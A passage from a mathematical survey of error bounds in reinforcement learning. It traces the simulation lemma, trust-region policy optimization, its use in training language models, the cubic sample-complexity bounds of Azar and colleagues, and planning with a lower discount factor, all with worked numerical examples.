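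The outer square comes from how Kearns and Singh treat rare transitions. They compare the probabilities of whole paths, so they need each transition probability to be accurate up to a factor close to 1. An absolute error of α guarantees this only for probabilities well above α. They therefore set aside paths that use a transition with probability below some β, which lowers the value by about βSTG. On the remaining paths, the relative error per step is at most α/β. Setting β = √α balances the two errors, and α must then be as small as the square of ε/(STG). This was enough for the polynomial bound they wanted, but it requires many samples because the number needed grows with the inverse square of α. A 2003 paper by Kakade, Kearns and Langford replaced the condition on each entry of the transition matrix with one on whole rows.

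The row condition is still hard to check when the model is a neural network, because ε_T is the worst error over all states and actions. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a version that averages the model error over the training data. It measures errors by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the expected logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. Let ε_m be the average divergence between the true and learned transitions, and let ε_π be the largest divergence, in any state, between the policy under evaluation and the one that collected the data. The error in value is then at most

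√2·γ√ε_m/(1−γ)² + 2√2·√ε_π/(1−γ)².

The bound still grows with the square of the effective horizon, and it has an extra term because a new policy visits states where the model has had less training. At γ = 0.99, with both divergences equal to 0.0001, the bound is 423, more than four times the largest possible value. Luo and colleagues attribute some algorithms' use of a learned model only for short simulations, of fewer than 10 steps, to this quadratic growth. Another remedy is to train a model that predicts several steps at once and so never takes its own predictions as input, but such predictions are harder to learn.

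### Counting each lost unit of probability once

A bound above 100 can't be the true worst case. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that worst case exactly:

|V̂ − V| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R) / (1 − γ(1−ε_T/2)).

Their proof tracks the overlap of two distributions, which is the sum over all states of the smaller of the two probabilities. Two rows with a total difference of ε_T have an overlap of at least 1 − ε_T/2. If both processes start in the same state, at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of the remaining overlap moves to the same next states in both at each step, so the overlap after t steps is at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t.

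Let m be the overlap at step t. On this common part, the expected rewards differ by at most ε_R per unit of probability. On the remaining 1 − m, one process might receive a reward of 1 and the other 0. The difference in expected reward at step t is therefore at most

ε_R·m + (1 − m) = 1 − (1−ε_R)m.

Putting (1−ε_T/2)^t in place of m, multiplying by γ^t and summing over t gives the bound.

The usual proof of the simulation lemma in effect subtracts another ε_T/2 from the two processes' common probability at every step, for a total of tε_T/2 after t steps. Summing γ^t·tε_T/2 over all t gives γε_T/(2(1−γ)²), the old bound for transition errors. With ε_T = 0.1, the total subtracted exceeds 1 after 20 steps. This overcounts because the processes can separate only once, so each step can reduce only the probability that they have not yet separated.

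For correct rewards, the tight bound equals the old one divided by 1 + γε_T/(2(1−γ)). At γ = 0.99 this gives:

| ε_T | Old bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.95 | 4.72 |
| 0.01 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.1 | 495 | 83.2 |
| 1 | 4,950 | 98.0 |

At an ε_T of about 0.02, the old bound passes 100, the largest possible error, while the tight bound is 50. The two nearly agree for small errors, and Lobel and Parr point out that the old bound is the linear part of the tight one, so no smaller linear bound can hold. The factor of 1/(1−γ)² is therefore accurate when ε_T is small compared with 1−γ, but an overestimate for larger errors. If ε_T stays fixed while γ approaches 1, the worst-case error grows only like 1/(1−γ), because it can't grow faster than the values themselves.

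The two-state example shows that the bound is tight. Let the true process never leave state 1, so that V = 1/(1−γ). Let the estimated process leave it with probability ε_T/2, and let the estimated reward be 1 − ε_R. The true and estimated transition probabilities from state 1 then differ by ε_T in total, and the estimated value is (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−ε_T/2)). The gap between the true and estimated values equals the bound, including the constants. With correct rewards, γ = 0.99 and ε_T = 0.01, the true value is 100 and the estimated value is 66.9.

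The bound is tight for the worst MDP but can be loose for others. When the leaving probability was 0.02 and the estimate 0.01, the gap was 16.7, while the tight bound for ε_T = 0.02 is 49.7. The bound is larger because it doesn't account for the true process soon leaving state 1 anyway.

The same argument works without discounting over H steps. When the rewards are correct, the old bound is ε_T·H(H−1)/4 and the tight one is H − (2/ε_T)(1 − (1−ε_T/2)^H). With H = 100 and ε_T = 0.1, they are 247.5 and 80.1. Lobel and Parr also apply the idea to options, sub-policies that run for several steps until they reach a stopping condition. An earlier bound by David Abel and colleagues multiplies even the error in an option's reward by 1/(1−γ)². The new bound multiplies that error by only 1/(1−γ), so the extra factor came from the earlier analysis.

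### The performance difference lemma

The identity behind the simulation lemma has a counterpart for changes of policy. Let π be the old policy, with values V and advantages A, and let π′ be the new one, with values V′, rewards r′ and transition matrix P′. Define

ā(s) = Σₐ π′(a|s) A(s,a),

the average advantage in state s when the new policy chooses the action and the old one takes over afterwards. By the definition of the advantage, ā = r′ + γP′V − V. Since V′ = r′ + γP′V′,

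V′ − V = ā + γP′(V′ − V), so V′ − V = (I − γP′)⁻¹ ā.

This is the performance difference lemma of Kakade and Langford. Papers usually write it with the distribution d′, which is the row of the resolvent for the starting state multiplied by 1−γ:

V′(s₀) − V(s₀) = (1/(1−γ)) · E[ā(s)], with s drawn from d′.

The formula has a single factor of 1/(1−γ), which comes from summing advantages over time. The formula is an equality, so this step adds no slack.

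The machine from the first section provides a check. At γ = 0.9, running it gently has value 7.34, and the advantage of running it hard is −0.0642. A machine that always runs hard makes 6.90 discounted visits to the working state. Multiplying the advantage by the number of visits gives −0.443, which is the difference between the value of always running hard, 6.90, and the value of running gently, 7.34.

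If ā is nonnegative in every state, the new policy is at least as good as the old one in every state, which is why exact policy iteration never makes the policy worse. Adding up the losses from the individual greedy choices also gives the greedy-policy bound.

### Using the old policy's states

The lemma has a practical drawback, because the visits belong to the new policy and the agent only has data from the old one. Kakade and Langford therefore worked with what one can compute from old data, the surrogate

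(1/(1−γ)) · E[ā(s)], with s drawn from d,

where d is the old policy's distribution of visits. In the machine example, the gentle policy makes 9.17 discounted visits to the working state, so the surrogate predicts a change of −0.589 instead of −0.443. It ignores the fact that a machine that runs hard breaks sooner and then has nothing more to lose.

The second factor of 1/(1−γ) enters with this substitution. The total variation distance between two distributions is half their total absolute difference. If the two policies are within total variation α in every state, their distributions over next states are too, and after t steps the distributions over states are within tα. This is the same drift as in the old simulation lemma. At step t, the surrogate's error is at most 2tα times the largest absolute value of ā. Weighting by γ^t and summing, the error is at most

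2αγ/(1−γ)² · max|ā|.

The size of ā also shrinks with α. Kakade and Langford considered new policies that follow the old one with probability 1−α and some other policy with probability α. If ε is the largest average advantage of that other policy, in absolute value, then ā is at most αε in size and the error is at most

2εγα²/(1−γ)².

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) extended the bound to arbitrary changes of policy. Here ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action, and ā can reach 2αε because a policy can move probability from an action with advantage −ε to one with advantage ε. The constant therefore becomes 4. In both versions ε is a difference of values and can be as large as 1/(1−γ), so the worst-case bound in terms of the rewards is cubic in the effective horizon.

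Two states are enough to show that the drift is real. In state 1 the usual action gives a reward of 0.5 and stays there. The alternative gives 1 and leads to state 2. In state 2 both actions stay, and the usual one gives 0.5 and the alternative 0. With γ = 0.99 the old policy, which always takes the usual action, has value 50 in both states. The alternative has an advantage of 0.5 in state 1 and −0.5 in state 2. Now let the new policy choose the alternative with probability α in both states, starting from state 1:

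| α | Change predicted from old visits | True change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.041 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0025 |
| 0.02 | 1 | −0.33 |

The old policy never visits state 2, so the surrogate omits the loss there. Changing 2% of the decisions is enough to turn a predicted gain into a loss. At α = 0.001, the surrogate is off by 0.0090, and Kakade and Langford's bound on the error is 0.0099. For small changes of policy, the square of 1/(1−γ) is therefore also unavoidable. For larger changes, the overlap argument again reduces the bound. In this example, it does so by a factor of 1 + γα/(1−γ), and the reduced bound is exact.

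### Trust regions

The surrogate minus its largest possible error is a lower bound on the true improvement. An algorithm that maximizes this lower bound in every round can never make the policy worse. For Kakade and Langford's mixtures, the best step is easy to work out. Let g be the average of the other policy's advantage over the old policy's visits. The lower bound is gα/(1−γ) − 2εγα²/(1−γ)², which is largest at

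α = g(1−γ)/(4εγ).

At γ = 0.99 and g = ε/2, this is 0.0013, so the new policy may deviate from the old one about once in 800 decisions. The guaranteed improvement is g²/(8εγ). The factor 1/(1−γ) no longer appears explicitly because the short step cancels both occurrences. Kakade (2003) covers this method in a chapter of his doctoral thesis, *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*. He explains that such guarantees are appealing because they depend polynomially on the horizon and not at all on the number of states, which can be huge or infinite in realistic problems.

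Schulman and colleagues state their penalty in terms of the KL divergence, which is never smaller than the square of the total variation distance α. The coefficient is 4εγ/(1−γ)², or 39,600ε at γ = 0.99, and they remark that it would make steps very small. The surrogate gain is at most 2αε/(1−γ), so the penalty cancels any gain once α reaches (1−γ)/(2γ), which is about half a percent at the same γ. The overlap correction only doubles this limit on α.

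Their practical algorithm, TRPO, drops the coefficient. It maximizes the surrogate under a fixed, user-chosen limit on the average KL divergence, called the trust region. TRPO learned simulated swimming, hopping and walking, and played Atari games from screen images. Its policies usually improved from round to round, but the theorem no longer guaranteed this because it uses the largest divergence in any state, not the average. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) partly addressed this with a bound that uses an average divergence. That bound implies a limit on how much worse a TRPO step can make the policy.

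*Taylor Expansion Policy Optimization* (2020) writes the change in value between two policies as a series whose first term is the surrogate, so higher-order terms can be kept as well. If the policies differ by at most ε in total absolute difference, the bound on each term is γε/(1−γ) times the bound on the one before. The series is therefore guaranteed to converge only if ε is below (1−γ)/γ, which is about 0.01 at γ = 0.99. Adding higher-order terms makes the estimate more accurate within this range but doesn't widen the range.

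### Language models and the finite horizon

Developers now use descendants of TRPO to train language models to reason. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the reward usually arrives after the last token. There is usually no discounting, so γ = 1 and a bound that contains 1/(1−γ) becomes infinite. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the trust region a radius of (1−γ)/(8γ) and notes that this radius is zero at γ = 1.

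The argument still holds because a response has a finite length T. The performance difference becomes the sum of ā over T steps, with each state drawn from the new policy. The drift is still tα after t steps, and summing it gives a factor of T(T−1)/2 in place of γ/(1−γ)². *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) thus derives a penalty of 2ξT(T−1)α², where ξ is the largest absolute reward.

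Melo, Abate and Gal (2025), in *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, use both versions of the bound to justify an algorithm called CAPO. Before each update, CAPO estimates from the model's last layer how much each token would shift the policy and the objective, and it leaves out tokens with too large an effect. The accompanying theorem promises improvement if the predicted gain is at least C√D, where D is a limit on the average KL divergence. The constant is

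- C = 2√2·γε/(1−γ)² with discounting,
- C = T·√((T−1)(2T−1)/3)·ε for a response of T tokens.

For long responses, the second constant is about 0.82T²ε. Melo and colleagues conclude that T replaces 1/(1−γ) and that the bounds are equally tight in their respective settings.

Neither is tight enough for the theorem to apply. The proof bounds ā by ε, even though ā shrinks as the policies get closer. The penalty is therefore proportional to the distance between the policies, not to its square, and a shorter step reduces the gain just as much as the penalty. The predicted gain can't exceed √2·Tε√D, which is less than C√D for any response of three or more tokens. At 1,024 tokens, the limit in the experiments, the penalty is at least 590 times the largest possible gain. In the discounted version, the condition can't be met for any γ above 1/3. Schulman and colleagues' penalty doesn't have this problem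 because it is quadratic in the distance, so it becomes negligible for small enough steps.

Judged on their own, the experiments show an effect. Melo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with a learning rate five times the usual one and batches a twelfth of the usual size. The standard methods collapsed under these settings, but CAPO stayed stable while rejecting fewer than 8% of the tokens. It needed 30 times fewer generated responses than the standard method GRPO did at its usual, cautious settings, and nine times fewer on eight test benchmarks.

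How far the quadratic penalty is from being useful at this scale is clear from a calculation by Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*. For 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 per token, the classical bound on the surrogate's error is 1,677, although the reward can't exceed 1. They improve it in several ways:

| Bound on the surrogate's error | Value |
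|---|---|
| Classical | 1,677 |
| Drift capped at 1 | 113.8 |
| Drift computed from the accumulated KL divergence | 35.0 |
| Drift computed from a total KL divergence of 0.01 for the whole response | 8.2 |

Capping the drift corresponds to Lobel and Parr's correction. The next improvement works because KL divergences add up over the steps, while the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. The drift then grows with √t instead of t, and the bound with T^(3/2) instead of T². The last bound uses the fact that most tokens may hardly change. Li and colleagues describe their guarantees as the first that are not vacuous for long responses, but in this example even the bound of 8.2 is vacuous, because the reward is at most 1. If both divergences were ten times smaller, the bound would be 0.82.

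Another line of work keeps the trust region but measures distance differently. PPO, which succeeded TRPO and is the basis of GRPO, limits the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each sampled token. Qi and colleagues argue that this ratio poorly reflects the total variation distance in the bound. Raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100, which PPO cuts off, even though little probability has moved. PPO may allow a drop from 0.99 to 0.80, a much larger change, because the ratio is 0.81. In their experiments, a limit based on estimated total variation was more stable and efficient than GRPO.

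The position of a token also matters, since a change at an early token alters the states at all later ones. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore sets stricter limits at the start of a response and relaxes them towards the end. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) still uses the discounted bound from Schulman and colleagues, with the constant 4 and the square of 1/(1−γ) unchanged.

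## 2003 to 2013: why the number of samples grows with the third power

The simulation lemma bounds the error in values caused by an error in the transition probabilities. How much data an agent needs to estimate these probabilities well enough depends on how quickly its averages converge and on how much the effective horizon magnifies the remaining error. In 2003 the best upper bound on the number of samples needed to estimate the optimal Q-function grew with the fourth power of 1/(1−γ). By 2013 the exponent was three, with a matching lower bound.

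### A simulator and n samples per pair

Theorists usually study this question with a generative model, the simulator from the first section. According to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), simulators of complex real-world environments already exist in several applications. Kakade credits the generative model to Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng (1999) and describes it as a much weaker assumption than full knowledge of the MDP, but a much stronger one than a single unbroken run of experience. It is stronger than a single run because the agent can sample any state without first having to reach it. Jamieson, in *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model*, calls it the most favourable way to collect data.

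The plug-in method draws n next states for each of the SA state-action pairs and estimates P(s′|s,a) by the fraction of samples that landed in s′. It then solves the estimated MDP by value iteration or policy iteration. Planning needs no further samples, so the total is nSA. The analysis assumes the rewards are known because the transitions are harder to estimate.

### The simple count

Jamieson points out that a planner can estimate Q* without an accurate estimate of every row of the transition matrix. It is enough that the samples give nearly the right average of one function, V*. Accurate estimates of every row would let the simulation lemma cover all policies at once, but each row has S entries, so n would have to grow with S.

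Let Q̂* and V̂* be the optimal Q-function and value function of the estimated MDP. The two Bellman equations are Q* = r + γPV* and Q̂* = r + γP̂V̂*. Subtracting them, and adding and subtracting γP̂V*, gives

Q* − Q̂* = γ(P − P̂)V* + γP̂(V* − V̂*).

No entry of the last term exceeds γ‖Q* − Q̂*‖, and so

‖Q* − Q̂*‖ ≤ γ/(1−γ) · ‖(P − P̂)V*‖.

Each entry of (P − P̂)V* is the difference between an expected value and an average over n samples. V* is unknown but fixed, so the samples are independent numbers between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average can stray, using only the range of the numbers. With probability at least 1−δ, every entry is at most

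1/(1−γ) · √(L/(2n)), where L = log(2SA/δ).

The same step with V̂* in place of V* would be invalid, because V̂* depends on the samples that the average uses.

Combining the two bounds gives an error of at most γ/(1−γ)² · √(L/(2n)), and setting this to ε gives

n = γ²L / (2(1−γ)⁴ε²).

The error contains the same two factors of 1/(1−γ) as the simulation lemma. Because the error shrinks only with the square root of n, both factors are squared in the required n, which therefore grows with 1/(1−γ)⁴. With 100 states, 5 actions, γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, n is about 485 million samples per state-action pair.

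The fourth power applies to estimating Q*. A policy that acts greedily on the estimate can lose 2/(1−γ) times the estimate's error, so the same argument gives a sixth power for finding an ε-optimal policy. *Minimax PAC Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Munos and Kappen, 2013) reports that these were the best upper bounds at the time, while the best lower bound had only the second power.

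Kakade had avoided part of the loss in 2003 with phased value iteration, which draws a fresh batch of samples for each of T sweeps. Each sweep is allowed an error of about ε/T and values can reach T, so each batch needs about T⁴/ε² samples per state-action pair, and the T batches together need about T⁵/ε². Kakade scales values to lie between 0 and 1, which reduces the power of T from five to three. The method keeps a separate greedy policy for each sweep, so the greedy bound does not apply. Kakade did not see how to prove the same result for a stationary policy.

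Bounds for agents without a simulator had similar exponents. These bounds usually limit the number of time steps at which the agent's policy is more than ε worse than optimal. In *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, Lattimore and Hutter (2012) report that the best published bound, by István Szita and Csaba Szepesvári (2010), grew with the sixth power of 1/(1−γ), and that a bound from an unpublished 2011 talk by Peter Auer grew with the fourth.

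### Large jumps in value are rare

Hoeffding's inequality must hold for every distribution between 0 and 1/(1−γ), and the worst is a fair coin flip between the two ends. At γ = 0.99, that has a standard deviation of 50. In the two-state example, if the process leaves state 1 with probability 0.01, the next state has value 50.3 with probability 0.99 and 0 otherwise, so the standard deviation is only 5. An average over n samples is then typically off by 5/√n instead of 50/√n. Since the error is ten times smaller, the same accuracy takes a hundred times fewer samples, which saves one power of 1/(1−γ).

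Lattimore and Hutter use a two-state process like this one to explain why they replace Hoeffding's inequality with Bernstein's. Up to a small change in L, Bernstein's inequality bounds the error of an average by the standard deviation times √(2L/n), plus a term that shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n.

Some MDPs contain fair coin flips between a value of 100 and a value of 0. Bernstein's inequality helps in general only if such flips don't occur at every step, and they can't. At γ = 0.99, a variance of 2,500 at every step would give the return a variance of about 126,000, but the return lies between 0 and 100, so its variance is at most 2,500.

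### The variance of the whole return

The exact version of this argument is a Bellman equation for variances, which Matthew Sobel published in 1982. Fix a policy that chooses one action in each state. Let G be the random discounted return from state s, and G′ the return from the next state s′, so that G = r + γG′. Then

G − V(s) = γ(G′ − V(s′)) + (r + γV(s′) − V(s)).

The first part is the luck still to come after s′, and the second is the luck in reaching s′. Once s′ is known, the first part has mean zero, so the two parts are uncorrelated and their variances add. Let W(s) be the variance of the return from s, and let σ(s)² = γ²·Var[V(s′)] be the variance from one step. The equation is

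W(s) = σ(s)² + γ² Σₛ′ P_π(s,s′) W(s′).

It has the same form as the equation for V, with σ² as the reward and γ² as the discount factor. So W(s) is the expected sum of the one-step variances along the way, with weight γ^(2t) at step t. The return lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), and its variance is at most a quarter of the square of that range:

W(s) ≤ 1/(4(1−γ)²).

In the two-state example with γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, the one-step variance is 24.5 in state 1 and zero in state 0. The expected number of visits to state 1, with a visit at step t weighted by γ^(2t), is 33.7. This gives W = 825 and a standard deviation of 29 for the return, which is within the limit of 50.

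### From variances to the error in value

Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, combine Sobel's equation with Bernstein's inequality. The one-step error in state s is about σ(s)·√(2L/n), and the resolvent adds these errors up over time. Apart from smaller terms, the error in value is therefore at most

√(2L/n) · E[σ(s₀) + γσ(s₁) + γ²σ(s₂) + …].

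This is a sum of standard deviations, whereas Sobel's equation limits a sum of variances. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality connects the two. For non-negative weights w_t and numbers x_t, it states that Σ w_t x_t is at most √(Σ w_t) · √(Σ w_t x_t²). With w_t = γ^t, the weights add up to 1/(1−γ), and

E[Σ γ^t σ(s_t)] ≤ √(1/(1−γ)) · √(E[Σ γ^t σ(s_t)²]).

The variances now have weight γ^t instead of γ^(2t), which at most doubles their worst-case sum. This follows from writing Sobel's equation as σ² = (W − γP_πW) + γ(1−γ)P_πW and applying the resolvent, which turns the bracketed term into W and the other term into at most γ times the largest entry of W. Azar and colleagues instead handle the change in weights by cutting time into blocks and applying Cauchy–Schwarz within each block.

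The sum of variances is therefore at most 2/(4(1−γ)²), and the sum of standard deviations at most 1/√(2(1−γ)³). Multiplying by √(2L/n) gives an error in value of about

√( L / ((1−γ)³n) ),

so n grows like L/((1−γ)³ε²).

At γ = 0.99, the variances add up to at most 5,000 over a total weight of 100 steps. The sum of standard deviations is largest when the variance is spread evenly, at 50 per step. Each standard deviation is then about 7, for a sum of 707. The simple count assumes a standard deviation of 50 at all 100 steps, for a sum of 5,000. In the two-state example, the sum is 249.

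The full proof has to deal with a complication. The resolvent in the error bound belongs to the estimated MDP, while the variances are those of V* in the true one. Azar and colleagues show that each true variance exceeds its estimated counterpart only slightly, and the proof uses the simple fourth-power argument to control the difference. This leaves extra terms that shrink like n^(−3/4) and 1/n. Their theorem covers errors ε below 1 and states that

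n = 68·log(12SA/δ) / ((1−γ)³ε²)

samples per pair are enough to estimate Q*. For the earlier example of 100 states and 5 actions, evaluated at ε = 1, the formula gives 795 million, which is more than the 485 million of the simple count. The constant of 68 outweighs the saved power until the effective horizon reaches about 160. At γ = 0.999 the new bound is six times smaller than the old one.

The 2013 paper also proves the third power for the greedy policy, where the earlier exponent was six. Azar and colleagues could prove this only for ε up to about 1/√((1−γ)S), ignoring constants. At γ = 0.99, this limit is 1 for 100 states and 0.1 for 10,000. The difficulty is again that the policy depends on the samples. To bound its value, they rely on the accuracy of whole rows, which requires n to be at least of order S/(1−γ)².

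### A state that repeats

Proving a lower bound requires MDPs on which every algorithm needs many samples. Kakade's 2003 construction placed one useful action among many useless ones. An algorithm only had to see that action's rare effect once, so the bound grew with 1/ε rather than 1/ε². Later constructions gave 1/ε² but only two powers of the effective horizon, because a single random step determined all later rewards. Suppose a state leads with equal probability to a state that gives a reward of 1 forever or to one that gives 0 forever. Changing the probability by α changes the value by about α/(1−γ), so an effect of size ε corresponds to α = ε(1−γ). Detecting a bias of α in a coin takes on the order of 1/α² flips, which is 1/((1−γ)²ε²) here.

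Azar and colleagues gain the third power by letting the random step repeat. Each state-action pair of interest leads to its own copy of the two-state example, in which state 1 repeats with probability q = 1−p. State 1 is worth 1/(1−γq), and raising q by α raises its value by about

γα/(1−γq)².

If 1−q is of order 1−γ, this is α/(1−γ)² up to a constant. The small change in q now affects every step spent in the state, and each departure loses a value of order 1/(1−γ).

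Now suppose that an algorithm draws n samples from the repeating state. On average it sees n(1−q) departures, and this number fluctuates by about √(n(1−q)). A change of α in q shifts the average by nα. The shift stands out from the fluctuations only if nα is at least √(n(1−q)), which means

n ≥ (1−q)/α², or about (1−γ)/α².

A change of ε in value corresponds to α = ε(1−γ)². Substituting this into (1−γ)/α² gives n of order 1/((1−γ)³ε²). For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, α is 0.0001 and n is 0.01/0.0001², or a million samples per state-action pair.

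That figure ignores constants. With the exact formulas, the answer depends on how long the state lasts:

| Probability of leaving, 1−q | Value of the state | Change in q that moves the value by 1 | Samples until the shift equals the fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 91.0 | 0.00012 | 67,000 |
| 0.0034 | 75.0 | 0.00018 | 104,000 |
| 0.01 | 50.3 | 0.00040 | 62,000 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 0.012 | 620 |

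A state that the process leaves quickly is easy because errors have little time to accumulate. A state that it almost never leaves is also easier because the number of departures fluctuates very little. The hardest case, which Azar and colleagues chose, is a leaving probability of (1−γ)/(3γ), so the process stays in the state for about three times the effective horizon. At γ = 0.999 the largest entry in the last column would be about 105 million, a thousand times more, which is consistent with growth in the third power.

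To turn this into a theorem about all algorithms, Azar and colleagues compare two MDPs whose values differ by more than 2ε, so that no estimate can be within ε of both. When n is too small, data that are typical of one MDP are also fairly likely in the other. An algorithm that is almost always right about the first must then be wrong too often about the second. Samples from one copy reveal nothing about the others, so the algorithm has to repeat the work for every pair. The resulting lower bound on the total number of samples is

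SA · log(SA/(72δ)) / (8100(1−γ)³ε²).

The lower bound has the same powers of 1/(1−γ) and ε as the upper bound, but its constant is 1/8100 and the upper bound's is 68, a factor of 550,800 apart. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (Zurek and Chen, 2026) describes gaps in the 2013 version of the proof, though later proofs confirm the exponent.

### What the three powers mean

Two of the three powers come from the units of the error, as in the first section. If the error is measured as a fraction f of the largest possible value, the number of samples scales as 1/((1−γ)f²), which has only one power of the effective horizon.

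The repeating state shows where the remaining power comes from. Its value depends on how long it lasts, and estimating that duration to within a fraction f takes about 1/f² observed departures. A departure occurs only about once in 1/(1−γ) samples. At γ = 0.99, one percent accuracy takes about 10,000 departures at about 100 samples each, or a million samples in total. Ten percent accuracy takes only 100 departures, or 10,000 samples. At γ = 0.999, departures are ten times rarer, so ten percent accuracy takes 100,000 samples, while an absolute error of 1 takes a billion.

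Simulating whole runs of one fixed policy gives the same exponent. The variance of the return is of order 1/(1−γ)² in the worst case, so an average over about 1/((1−γ)²ε²) runs is accurate to within ε. Each run must last about 1/(1−γ) steps, or somewhat longer to make the error from ending it early negligible. Two of the three powers therefore come from the variance of the return and one from the length of a run.

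### The third power in exploration

In the same year, Lattimore and Hutter proved a bound with the third power of 1/(1−γ) for agents without a simulator. Their agent plans for the most favourable MDP compatible with its data. It therefore visits states it knows little about, where it either collects high rewards or learns that the rewards are lower than it assumed. Bernstein's inequality shrinks the set of compatible MDPs, and Sobel's equation and Cauchy–Schwarz then remove a power of 1/(1−γ), much as they do with a simulator.

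In their lower bound, the third factor of 1/(1−γ) comes instead from how long the agent follows a bad policy, not from how many samples it needs to correct it. In the decisive state, every action leads to either a long-lasting state that pays 1 or a long-lasting state that pays 0. All actions but one lead to the two states with equal probability, and the exception has a probability 16ε(1−γ) higher of reaching the state that pays 1. As in the coin example, it takes on the order of 1/((1−γ)²ε²) trials per action to find the better one. Before each trial, the agent has to pass through a waiting state that lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average. It can't learn anything there, but if it is going to choose wrongly afterwards, its policy is already more than ε worse than optimal. Each wrong choice can therefore add about 1/(1−γ) steps to the count.

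The upper bound applies only if each action has at most two possible next states, a restriction Lattimore and Hutter suspected was unnecessary. To remove it, they replace each action with a tree of two-way branches, which multiplies the bound by S, up to logarithmic factors. For 100 states at γ = 0.99, this factor of 100 cancels the gain from reducing Auer's fourth power to the third.

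## From 2008: choosing a shorter horizon than the task's

The bounds so far use the same γ to set how much later rewards are worth in the task and to compute a policy, but the two uses can have different discount factors. Let γ_eval be the task discount factor, which determines how good a policy is, and let γ be the planning discount factor, which an engineer is free to choose. Their effective horizons are h_eval = 1/(1−γ_eval) and h = 1/(1−γ).

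If the model and the computation are exact, planning with a γ below γ_eval can't improve the policy. If the model or the value function has errors, a lower γ can improve the policy, even though the policy is still evaluated with γ_eval, because it reduces the factor by which planning magnifies those errors.

### Tetris with a horizon of seven pieces

In *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor* (2008), Petrik and Scherrer greatly improved a Tetris player by lowering its discount factor. They trained the player by approximate value iteration, with a value function computed from standard features of the board. Tetris has no natural discounting, since a line removed late in the game counts as much as one removed early. With γ = 1 the player removed about 4,000 lines per game, and with γ between 0.84 and 0.88 it removed a little over 20,000. At γ = 0.86 the effective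 horizon is about seven pieces. Earlier methods of this type had reached about 6,000 lines.

Petrik and Scherrer first looked for an explanation in the standard error bounds. They split the loss into a discount error, from planning with γ instead of γ_eval, and an approximation error. Lowering the discount factor reduces the weight of the reward at step t from γ_eval^t to γ^t. These reductions sum to h_eval − h, which bounds the discount error. They bounded the approximation error by 2γε/(1−γ)², the bound for approximate value iteration. They assumed that the error ε of each sweep is a fixed fraction f of the largest possible value, which turns the bound into 2γf/(1−γ)³.

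As γ falls, the discount error grows and the approximation error shrinks. For γ_eval = 0.9 and f = 0.01, the sum of the two bounds is 18 at γ = 0.9 and falls to a minimum of 6.9 at γ = 0.77. For γ_eval = 0.99, a lower γ reduces the sum even when each sweep is off by only 0.002% of the largest value.

Petrik and Scherrer did not think this fully explained their result. No policy can lose more than 1/(1−γ) under the discount factor γ, so in a given MDP the true approximation error can't keep growing with the cube of the effective horizon. The examples that attain the standard bound use a different MDP for each γ. If the approximation error grows only as fast as the discount error, lowering γ may not help.

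Their other explanation is that Tetris gives rewards only occasionally. A row has ten squares and a piece has four, so it takes 2.5 pieces on average to remove a line, whereas the approximation error enters at every step. If a reward of 1 arrives every 2.5 steps, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.89 reduces the value by about 36, compared with 91 if the reward arrived at every step. The total from an error of ε at every step still falls from 100ε to 9ε. But in their numerical example with γ_eval = 0.99, even this argument implies an improvement only if the approximation error is at least 40% of the largest possible value.

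### Fewer policies can look optimal

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied a different source of error, the estimation of a model from limited data. They explain the benefit of a lower γ as protection against overfitting. In supervised learning, a method overfits when it has so many candidate models that one of them matches the noise in the data. In planning, the candidates are the policies that could be optimal in the estimated MDP. When the rewards are known, these are all the policies that are optimal for some choice of transition probabilities. Lowering γ can only remove policies from this set.

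At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, so a single policy is optimal unless there are ties. The same is true for small positive γ in the machine example from the first section. Running the machine hard gives an immediate reward of 1, while running it gently gives 0.8 per step, or 0.8/(1−γ) in total if it never breaks. For γ below 0.2 this total is less than 1, so "hard" is better even if it always breaks the machine and "gentle" never does, and no data set can make the planner choose "gentle".

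The set can only grow with γ. For example, a policy that is optimal at γ = 0.9 for some transition probabilities is also optimal at γ = 0.99 for a slowed version of the same process, which at each step stays where it is with probability 10/11 and otherwise moves as before. Every policy has exactly ten times the value in the slowed process at γ = 0.99 that it has in the original at γ = 0.9, so the order of the policies is the same and the optimal policy remains optimal.

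When γ is close enough to 1, a policy can be optimal whatever actions it takes in all but two states. Jiang and colleagues prove this with transition probabilities under which the policy's chosen action always leads to the state with the highest reward, and every other action leads to a state with a lower reward. The process can't leave either state. Only the actions in these two states are fixed, so at least A^(S−2) of the A^S deterministic policies can be optimal. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is at least 256 out of 1,024.

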